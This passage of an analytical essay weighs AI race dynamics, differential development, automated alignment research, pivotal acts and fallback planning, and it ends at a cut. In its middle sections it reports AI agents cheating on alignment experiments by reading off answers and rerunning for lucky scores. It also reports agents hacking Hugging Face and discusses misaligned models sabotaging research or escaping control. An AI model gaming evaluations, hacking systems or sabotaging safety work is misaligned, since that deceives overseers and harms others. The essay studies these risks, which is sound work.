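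The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests it could reach nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

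These figures exclude unreleased models. If they are roughly right, the nearest rival to a careful American developer is another American developer. A six-month lead over China would cover the 3.6 months when safety progress is fastest in Bostrom's model, but a company could not use that lead to slow down while an American competitor was a few weeks behind. American companies would have to slow down together, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government help.

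The present gap is also a poor measure of how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. As tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and half of their progress depends on American models and chips. If American progress stopped for six months and they lost that help, they would close only three months of the gap. A leader can therefore slow down by more than its measured lead without being overtaken, but only if its followers rely on copying for much of their progress.

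### Whether the leader spends its lead

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. The best recent evidence that a leader might do this is Anthropic's decision to put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects that include alignment. Amodei says that no particular incident prompted the delay.

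Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which Kimi trails, and probably a larger share of any lead over OpenAI. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had good reason to reassure investors about growth. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading proves little about why investors bought, but they evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

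The sacrifice looks smaller given how fast the company is moving. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 46 weeks of work bring as much progress as 21 months did before, so even a complete six-week stop each year would leave the company moving much faster than it used to. This stop was also only partial, because researchers can go on improving existing models in the meantime. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that initial training will use only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024, while later stages of training will use 55%. The importance of initial training is still greater than its share of computing power, because it determines what the later stages can build on.

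Someone also has to decide when caution requires more than a delay. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and promises that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or why he expects to notice if it stops being true. Haggstrom suspects motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. He points to the end of an earlier essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he reads as the work of a man who sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. This is weak evidence because it infers Amodei's character from his prose. But the problem does not depend on his character. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a reason to keep going, and less careful rivals can use the same reason because they may believe the same of themselves.

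For countries, the second premise is harder to defend. The usual case for an American lead is that a democracy would use great power better than a dictatorship. That may be true, but it does not show that American companies are better at keeping AI under control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. He accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

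### How the race with China came to seem unavoidable

The first premise is that somebody will build dangerous AI regardless, and people in Washington usually take that somebody to be China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

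Companies then used China as a reason for many policies. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and tied every proposal to China, including looser copyright rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose model of growth and risk appears above, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

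Chinese policy looks different from the race these companies describe. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, which is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries. The latest five-year plan promises only to explore paths to general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require.

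Transformer is not neutral. It discloses that its main funder focuses on global catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its historical account shows that many people profited from talk of a race, but a claim that is useful to lobbyists can still be true. Published plans are also limited evidence of what a government would do if AGI seemed near.

There are good reasons to think the competition is real. Leading figures in Chinese AI openly compare their companies with American ones. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that in January the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tencent's chief AI scientist thought China could catch up in that time. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI,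 though they have far less money than their American competitors.

Both governments also reacted to Amodei's September proposal as competitors. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The proposal did call for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible, which was unlikely to persuade China to slow down.

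Real competition doesn't have to lead to an all-out race. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal soon after he made it, and the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Talk of a race can also discourage the people who might end it. When the American government published a plan whose first line announced a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety in China.

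Qian found that people in Washington wanted a larger lead so that the United States could slow down comfortably, but nobody could say how large it had to be. Qian thinks many of the fears that keep changing the target are exaggerated. For example, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. Qian warns that without an agreed target, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. A government or company that wants a lead for the sake of safety could avoid this by stating in advance how many months it needs, what safety work it would do in that time, and when it would stop trying to get further ahead.

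## Speeding up only the protective work

Someone who trusts no AI developer to win the race can still want some kinds of work to go faster. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently suppress a feasible and profitable technology, but thought people could influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. For example, a vaccine developed before a new virus appears can prevent a pandemic, but if it arrives a year after the virus, many people may already have died.

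General acceleration brings protective and dangerous technologies forward together and leaves their order unchanged. A pause on training stronger AI delays the dangerous technology, and it follows Bostrom's principle if protective work continues during the pause. An industry-wide pause needs companies or governments to agree, but a charity or a single laboratory can start speeding up protective work on its own.

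Slowing only the dangerous part can be hard even inside one company. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on those models fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### What protective work includes

Alignment research is the most discussed example. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. It also says nobody can assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. Its chief scientist thinks no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

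In biology, AI could help DNA manufacturers recognise orders for parts of a dangerous virus, and help laboratories design vaccines. AI forecasts could warn officials about an ability before a model has it. Negotiators could use AI to search for terms that two rival governments would both accept, or to check a draft treaty for ways a party could cheat.

In computer security, the same AI can help both attackers and defenders, and equal help can leave defenders worse off. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a published software patch into an attack, and hospitals need 30 days to install the patch, so the hospitals are exposed for ten days. If AI makes both the attackers and the programmers who write patches ten times faster, attackers need only two days. Installation still takes 30, so the hospitals are exposed for 28 days. Installing patches faster would protect them, but finding more flaws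 would not.

Persuasion may have a similar imbalance. A developer can train an AI to manipulate people by measuring whether it changes their minds. Training an AI to protect people from manipulation is harder, because somebody has to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate.

### How much faster protection has to be

Suppose that dangerous AI is 8 years away at today's pace, and that the safety research needed to handle it would take 12 years. The table shows how these invented figures change when AI speeds up both safety research and the research that leads to dangerous AI.

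| Speed-up from AI | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety research is finished | Gap | Capability progress during the gap, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 8 | year 12 | 4 years | 4 |
| Both double | year 4 | year 6 | 2 years | 4 |
| Safety triples, capability doubles | year 4 | year 4 | none | none |
| Safety 2.2×, capability 3.6× | year 2.2 | year 5.5 | 3.3 years | 12 |

Doubling both halves the gap on the calendar but makes nobody safer. Safety researchers have still finished only two-thirds of their work when dangerous AI arrives, and AI advances just as far beyond the danger point before they finish the rest. Tripling safety research while doubling capability research closes the gap completely. In general, safety research finishes in time if

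a / b ≥ S / C

where a and b are the speed-ups for safety and capability research, and S and C are the years each would take at today's pace. Here S/C is 1.5, so safety research has to gain at least one and a half times as much speed as capability research. If it needed 24 years instead of 12, tripling it would still leave it four years late.

The last row of the table shows how AI that is equally good at both kinds of work can make matters worse. Suppose AI makes the tasks it can do ten times faster, but 40% of safety research and 20% of capability research still depends on human judgment. Safety research then becomes only 2.2 times faster overall, while capability research becomes 3.6 times faster. Researchers have done about 41% of the safety work when dangerous AI arrives, compared with 67% without help from AI.

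Laws and treaties may not speed up at all. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would be ready three years before dangerous AI arrives in the first row, but a year after it arrives in the second and third. So work on faster negotiation could matter even if alignment research went very well.

Managers can also change the ratio by deciding who works on what. If a laboratory raises safety from 10% of its research effort to 30%, safety effort triples and capability effort falls by 22%. Results seldom grow in proportion to effort, but a shift of this size could outweigh a moderate difference in how well AI automates the two kinds of research.

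### When extra effort counts most

The safety tax is the extra money and time it takes to make a system safe, plus any performance lost in doing so. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, treats this tax as varying with the system's capability. It may be small for a chatbot and very large for an early superintelligence, so a single figure for the whole of AI development can mislead.

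Suppose that competition lets developers accept a safety tax of at most 25% of a system's cost. The tax is 10% for a coding agent, 40% for an automated researcher and 150% for an early superintelligence. Halving the tax on the coding agent saves developers money, but they would have taken the precautions anyway. Halving the tax on the automated researcher lowers it to 20%, so developers who would have skipped the precautions now take them. Halving the tax on the superintelligence lowers it to 75%, which is still above the 25% limit.

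On these numbers, extra effort helps most just before the automated researcher arrives. Effort at that point has a second benefit, because developers could use a trustworthy automated researcher to reduce the tax on superintelligence. If they skip the precautions, they can't rely on the researcher's safety work. The remaining 75% would call for something else, such as an agreement that requires every developer to accept the tax. Differential development lowers the tax and a slowdown lets developers accept a larger one, so each makes the other more useful.

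### How much AI is speeding up research

OpenAI's agents have doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, but the rate varies widely by kind of work. OpenAI reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI warns that some of the growth since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than from better models.

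The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed only 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models, and safety research relies heavily on evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that one researcher working on initial training credited AI with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, while another had an idea that worked well only after AI suggested a change. Researchers who monitor safety credited people with every idea they named. These are the recollections of a few staff members, but they suggest that AI helps capability research slightly more than safety research.

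By contrast, OpenAI says the documented time its people spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any of its major research areas. Some of those people were new, and others moved from different work. The growth sped up after July, when the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Progress in the models themselves has sped up much less than the use of agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of an index of AI capabilities. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By contrast, agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October.

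Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon, which *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises in Russian, found even less acceleration of AI research. It drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and detected no significant overall speedup. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but in September agents handled only 11.9% of code changes completely, up from 7.5% in April, and people still had to work on the rest. An internal index based on 92 tests had grown about 30% faster since April, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

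Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recent gains came from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, which covers the interview, gives no measurement of the effect. Google had released several new models in the meantime, so both accounts could be accurate, but the October report is better evidence because it gives numbers.

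METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is the main evidence of a large acceleration. The true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

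That estimate covers capabilities on well-specified tasks. If alignment research depends more on tasks that nobody can specify well, its speed-up is probably smaller. Yet if capability research doubles its pace, alignment research has to double its pace too, just to keep up. None of the three companies' overall figures measures whether alignment research has sped up that much.

### Tests of automated alignment research

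The burst of safety progress that Bostrom describes after AGI would require AI to do much of the alignment research. Two experiments in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested whether AI can do such research, using problems with measurable answers.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to have a weak model train a stronger one. The problem resembles supervising a superhuman AI, with the weak model standing in for people. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up only as good as its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by refining four existing methods. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

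The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming, and their second-best made performance on programming worse. When the company tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One was supposed to have the strong model use the weak model's guidance to judge whether programs were correct, but it ran the programs and read off the answers.

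In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to try next. The best method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

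For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the agents could be useful even if their average idea was worse.

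Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was crude. In 26 of the 39, an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a misaligned system that was trying to.

The experiment also measured the safety tax on a small scale. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The methods may therefore have made the models noticeably less useful without the test detecting it.

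In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with roughly 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score probably overstates the agent's success, because the agent was trying to raise that same score. Even so, the trial is an example of a weaker model helping to align a stronger one, as plans for automated alignment research require.

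The main dispute is how much of alignment resembles these problems. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers can already measure progress in many areas, including using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. In other areas, he says, they could write criteria for good work and refine them until they were hard to exploit. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about the pace. Half an hour of training allows hundreds of attempts, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers can't test for failures they haven't noticed. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

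### Accelerating the problem in order to solve it

An automated alignment researcher must be a capable researcher, so some people conclude that safety is a reason to build more capable AI. The AI safety company Conjecture rejected this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI is above 10% should regard faster public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. Exceptions might exist, but they would need much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

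Conjecture criticised the argument that publishing a capability advance does little harm if somebody else would soon publish it anyway. This argument can excuse an advance that comes as a by-product of safety work, but it isn't a reason to seek one. Even if publication brings dangerous AI forward by only a week, it is worthwhile only if it also produces more than a week's worth of safety progress.

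Defenders of limited acceleration reply that society adapts only to dangers it can see. They argue that openly available image generators made people take the threat of fake pictures seriously while the technology could do only limited harm. By the same reasoning, giving AI tools to security testers, who attack clients' systems with permission, would show organisations their weaknesses before criminals found them.

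This works only if developers know roughly where the serious danger begins and can stop before they reach it. Nobody knows where that point is, and competition makes stopping hard. Showing people what existing models can do is easier to justify than building stronger ones as a warning. The same is true of using existing models to automate alignment research. The agents that beat the human proposals ran on a model Anthropic had already released, so developers can do far more of this work without training a new one. A stronger model would be worth the risk only if the remaining problems were beyond existing models and solving them reduced the danger by more than the new model added.

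Anthropic practiced a form of differential development when it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. Secrecy about how to speed up AI development can reduce danger, but it also protects a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the company.

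### Whether alignment work speeds up the danger

The scientist Michael Nielsen makes a more fundamental objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever uses it. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity, and superintelligence could help people find it. An aligned system might refuse to help, but other people would build systems that don't refuse, or remove the safeguards from those that do. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing agents that could cause a pandemic.

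Nielsen thinks alignment research makes this situation arrive sooner because it makes AI easier to sell. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method. It made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success set off a race for investment and talent. He concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or a similar disaster more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

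Some readers took Nielsen to mean that developers should leave superintelligence unaligned. He replies that alignment may be necessary but is only one part of safety. A swimmer may need stronger arms to reach the Olympics, but will eventually swim worse by training only for arm strength. He also says he is not dismissing the danger of AI escaping human control, but argues that keeping control would not be enough.

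A better reply is that many defences need aligned AI. A hospital can't let an AI repair its computers if the AI might sabotage them, and governments can't rely on forecasts from a system that deceives them. A misaligned superintelligence might also kill everyone before any terrorist had time to use an aligned one. Esvelt's result concerns a model that anyone can download, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model in the same way unless they steal it or the developer lets them.

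These replies show that alignment work has benefits, but not that the benefits outweigh the harm from acceleration. In the example with a four-year gap, a method that saves two years of safety research and brings dangerous AI forward by one year cuts the gap to three years. If it brings dangerous AI forward by three years, the gap grows to five. Nobody knows how much safety research human feedback saves or how far it brings dangerous AI forward. Other developers might soon have made chatbots polite in some other way, and if so, Nielsen's example proves much less.

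His objection applies directly to automated alignment. If an agent can make a new model acceptable to customers in 60 hours, the developer can launch it sooner and use the time saved to work on the next one. A lower safety tax makes developers more likely to take precautions, but it also makes each launch cheaper. The benefit is clearer if the developer uses the saved time for further checks.

Nielsen suggests asking whether work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. Screening DNA orders and designing treaty inspections do well on this test, since neither makes a model easier to sell. Alignment research inside a company usually does badly. The test is too strict for research that uncovers hidden misbehaviour, because such research may give a company or a regulator the evidence it needs to delay a launch.

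## Why a plan presented as the only one is dangerous when it fails

Every argument for hastening needs the premise that no better slower path is available. Some people go further and call their own plan the only solution. That phrase combines three claims:

- No other plan would work.
- This plan would work.
- This plan is worth any cost.

The first claim can be true while the others are false. If every other plan is sure to fail and this one has a 5% chance of success, it is the only plan available, but it will still very likely fail.

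Whether people should try a plan depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of saving everyone and otherwise kills everyone. People should try it if they would have a 10% chance of surviving with no plan at all, but not if they would have a 40% chance. Their chance could be that high even if no other plan would help, because alignment might turn out to be easy anyway.

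It is also hard to be sure that nothing else would work. Suppose there are five alternatives, each with a 10% chance of working. Someone who examines each one will rightly judge it unlikely to work, yet there is a 41% chance that at least one would. That chance is lower if the alternatives share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises this problem about safety techniques.

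### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single intervention that prevents anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. In the version people argued about most in 2022, the first developer to build a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking rivals' computers or sending out tiny robots to destroy their chips. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) wrote that dozens of people, at least a dozen of them seriously, had told him this was the only or best way to reduce the risk of extinction.

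Two months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, explained why he thought somebody would have to do something of the kind. Yudkowsky is one of the earliest writers on AI risk and one of the most pessimistic. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level of ability, a misaligned AI kills everyone, so developers must align the first such system without a failed attempt to learn from.
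2. Refusing to build it is not enough. Two years after one developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
3. Building only a weak, safe system is not enough either, because somebody else will build a stronger one.
4. So the first developers must use a powerful, aligned AGI to stop everyone else.

His example is an AGI that burns all the world's graphics chips, though he says he does not advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He also rules out a gentler version, writing that "there are no pivotal weak acts." Stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power, and he thinks any AI with that much power is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it.

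Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think it follows that the first developer should stop them by force. Long before a company has AGI, it will probably have systems with other surprising abilities, and it can show these to influential people who doubted the danger. Those people can then help regulate AI. Critch does want humanity to have some way of destroying the hardware of an out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AGI developers to prepare it.

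In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described an alternative in which several states and companies each build part of an "AI immune system". They would make the internet far more secure and install devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another reader thought the devices would in practice be missiles, and wondered whether the system would fire one into China or Russia.

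A commenter on Critch's first post gave a better defence of the people he was criticising. The commenter wrote that they had committed no fallacy and were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments, adding that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This defence is fair, because someone can accept that force is not the only possibility, as Critch shows, and still think governments have almost no chance of succeeding.

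The record since then is mixed. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Critch's post a year later, a sceptical reader conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI work, though no ban was in sight. By late 2026, the heads of several leading companies had supported Amodei's proposal to slow down, but the American and Chinese presidents had both rejected it.

### How the belief does harm

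People who think everything depends on one plan will accept extreme steps to carry it out. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if the halt required it.

This follows from his estimate of the danger. Suppose that enforcing a halt brings a 2% chance of a war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 1% of all lives. If the halt cuts the risk of extinction from 99% to 50%, it saves far more lives than the war would be expected to take. If it cuts the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, the expected deaths from war are twice the expected number of lives saved. Nobody has measured the risk well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, and a government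 cannot undo a war it has started.

A second danger is that nobody prepares a fallback. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a safety researcher, describes the plan that many people in AI safety followed in 2024. They would gain time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. They would then build AI that could double or triple research productivity, and use it to find technical and political solutions. Although the solutions depended on this last step, it received the least effort because many people hoped to "wing it".

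According to the second part of the essay, most of the field's talent worked at Anthropic by 2026, and the field no longer really existed outside the company. The essay gives no figures, and several readers disagreed. One pointed to the many other safety organisations, and another thought the claim was plausible for technical research but false for governance and public opinion. A third said this had been the plan of the people around one research centre, and that his own colleagues had worked to keep other plans viable.

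It is also hard to admit that the only plan is failing, because that means admitting that everyone may die. Critch expected a company preparing a pivotal act to develop an "us against the world" attitude, so that colleagues would see new employees who disagreed as outsiders and stop trusting them. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky describes an excuse that AI companies can use for years. Until their systems can cause a catastrophe, managers can always say that they must move fast and raise money now to do good later.

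People sometimes report bad news about their own plan. The researcher who described the 2024 plan had helped write the original proposal for voluntary promises, and now thinks companies are unlikely to keep them. Several companies adopted weaker versions, and Anthropic, which pioneered the promises, later loosened its own. But by the time the essay appeared, two of the years the promises were supposed to make safer had passed.

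Finally, acting on the belief that only one plan can work can undermine the alternatives. If rivals learn that a company intends to disable their computers, they have reason to fear it and to try to reach AGI first. Governments and other laboratories will be less willing to work with the company, so the agreement its staff thought impossible becomes even less likely. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of bringing AI under control if no company is preparing a pivotal act, but only a 10% chance if one is. Preparing the act then improves humanity's chances only if it would work more than about 11% of the time after governments had failed.

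### Why long chains of conditions are fragile

A single plan can also fail because too many things have to go right. Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls a plan depth-first if it is a chain of steps that each need a condition to hold. If any condition is false, the whole plan fails. His example is Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, which he considered the best of any leading AI company's, though he had not checked for later changes.

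The table compares the eight conditions Dickens lists with the plan itself, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

| Condition in Dickens's reading | Position of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | They assume no large jumps for a given increase in computing power and research, but allow very fast progress over time |
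| There is enough time to respond to new abilities | There may be very little, so AI may have to speed up safety work too |
| Somebody can tell which abilities are dangerous | They study possible threats in advance and set test scores as warning levels |
| Tests reveal those abilities | They rely on tests, but warn that users may find ways to get more out of a released model |
| The AI that does alignment research is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can supervise it anyway | Only a method that produces an aligned model allows this use |
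| Google spends enough computing power on alignment | More investment may be necessary if AI helps capability research more than safety research |
| An AI able to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity | Monitoring and limits on access should prevent severe harm even from a misaligned model |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | They expect aligned systems to design their successors and align them better than people could |

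If each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, all eight hold only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). For the whole plan to have a 90% chance, each condition would need a 98.7% chance. If the conditions are not independent, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever failed together, to 90%, if they always failed together.

Dickens is mostly right about what the plan assumes, but he is too generous in praising Google for having three ways to get safe alignment research out of an AI. Shah and colleagues count on only one. They think a misaligned model could sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect. Even if the company prevented a model from doing severe harm, the model might not try its best to align the next one.

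*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* is also too harsh in calling the use of AI to align stronger AI a central feature of Google DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues treat it as a way to speed up alignment research "rather than as the primary aim". Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave the special dangers of superintelligence to later research, but call the technique a key part of safety if superintelligence comes. So the last four conditions in the table matter mainly for that later stage. If the other four each have a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold 66% of the time.

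A false assumption doesn't always lead to disaster either. If current methods of building AI stopped producing progress, much of Google's research would become less relevant, but the danger would lessen too. If a new method replaced them, Shah and colleagues say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They call the plan a roadmap with many open problems, and it has a second line of defence in case the first fails to produce an aligned model. They also name a condition that Dickens left out, that other leading developers take precautions too. Otherwise, people who want to misuse AI can go to the least careful company.

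### How hastening uses up the fallback

A failed plan may still leave time to try another. People can often recover the money and reputation they lose on it, but hastening AI uses up time, which almost every fallback needs. Researchers need time to try another alignment method, and governments need time to negotiate.

Suppose a slower plan has a 60% chance of success and, if it fails, leaves time for a fallback with a 50% chance of success. The total chance of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A faster plan has a 65% chance of success but leaves no time for the fallback. Someone who compares only the two main plans will choose the faster one and lower the total chance of success from 80% to 65%.

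In general, let s be the slower plan's chance of success, f the chance that the fallback works if that plan fails, and h the faster plan's chance. Hastening wins if

h > s + (1 − s) × f

The table gives the chance of success that the faster plan has to exceed.

| Slower plan succeeds | No fallback | Fallback works 10% of the time | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
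| 60% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 85% | 90% |

If the slower plan has a 60% chance of working and the faster one has a 65% chance, hastening is better only if the slower plan's fallback would work less than 12.5% of the time. A fallback adds most when the main plan is weak, so people who distrust the slower plan should care more about having one. But many of them also distrust the fallback, and if they are right about both, their case for speed is sound.

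The faster plan might leave part of the fallback intact. If it has a 65% chance of success, it beats the slower plan's 80% as long as the fallback works at least 43% of the time, instead of 50%. This is easier when people speed up only protective work, which can strengthen the fallback. Speeding up a company's path to AGI gives everyone less time to prepare a fallback.

The 80% figure leaves out the dangers of waiting. If waiting brought more than about a 19% chance that humanity would be lost before either slower plan could work, hastening, at 65%, would be the better choice. A background hazard of 0.5% a year would take 41 years to reach that level, and a hazard of 1% a year would take 21. A five-year wait would therefore not favour hastening at either rate.

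A slower plan can also make its own fallback worse. If the slowdown that Forethought criticises collapsed, for example, countries would race again with far more chips than before. Anyone using the formula should estimate f for the world after the plan fails, which may be worse than the present one.

People also have to notice that the main plan is failing while they can still change course. According to Yudkowsky, there is no second attempt after a dangerous AI is running. Suppose developers have a 60% chance of noticing in time, and the fallback then has an 80% chance of working. If the main plan fails, the chance of recovery is 48%, which brings the slower plan's total chance of success to 79%. If developers' faith in the plan halves their chance of noticing, the total falls to 70%, even though the plan and the fallback are as good as before.

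### When committing to one plan is right

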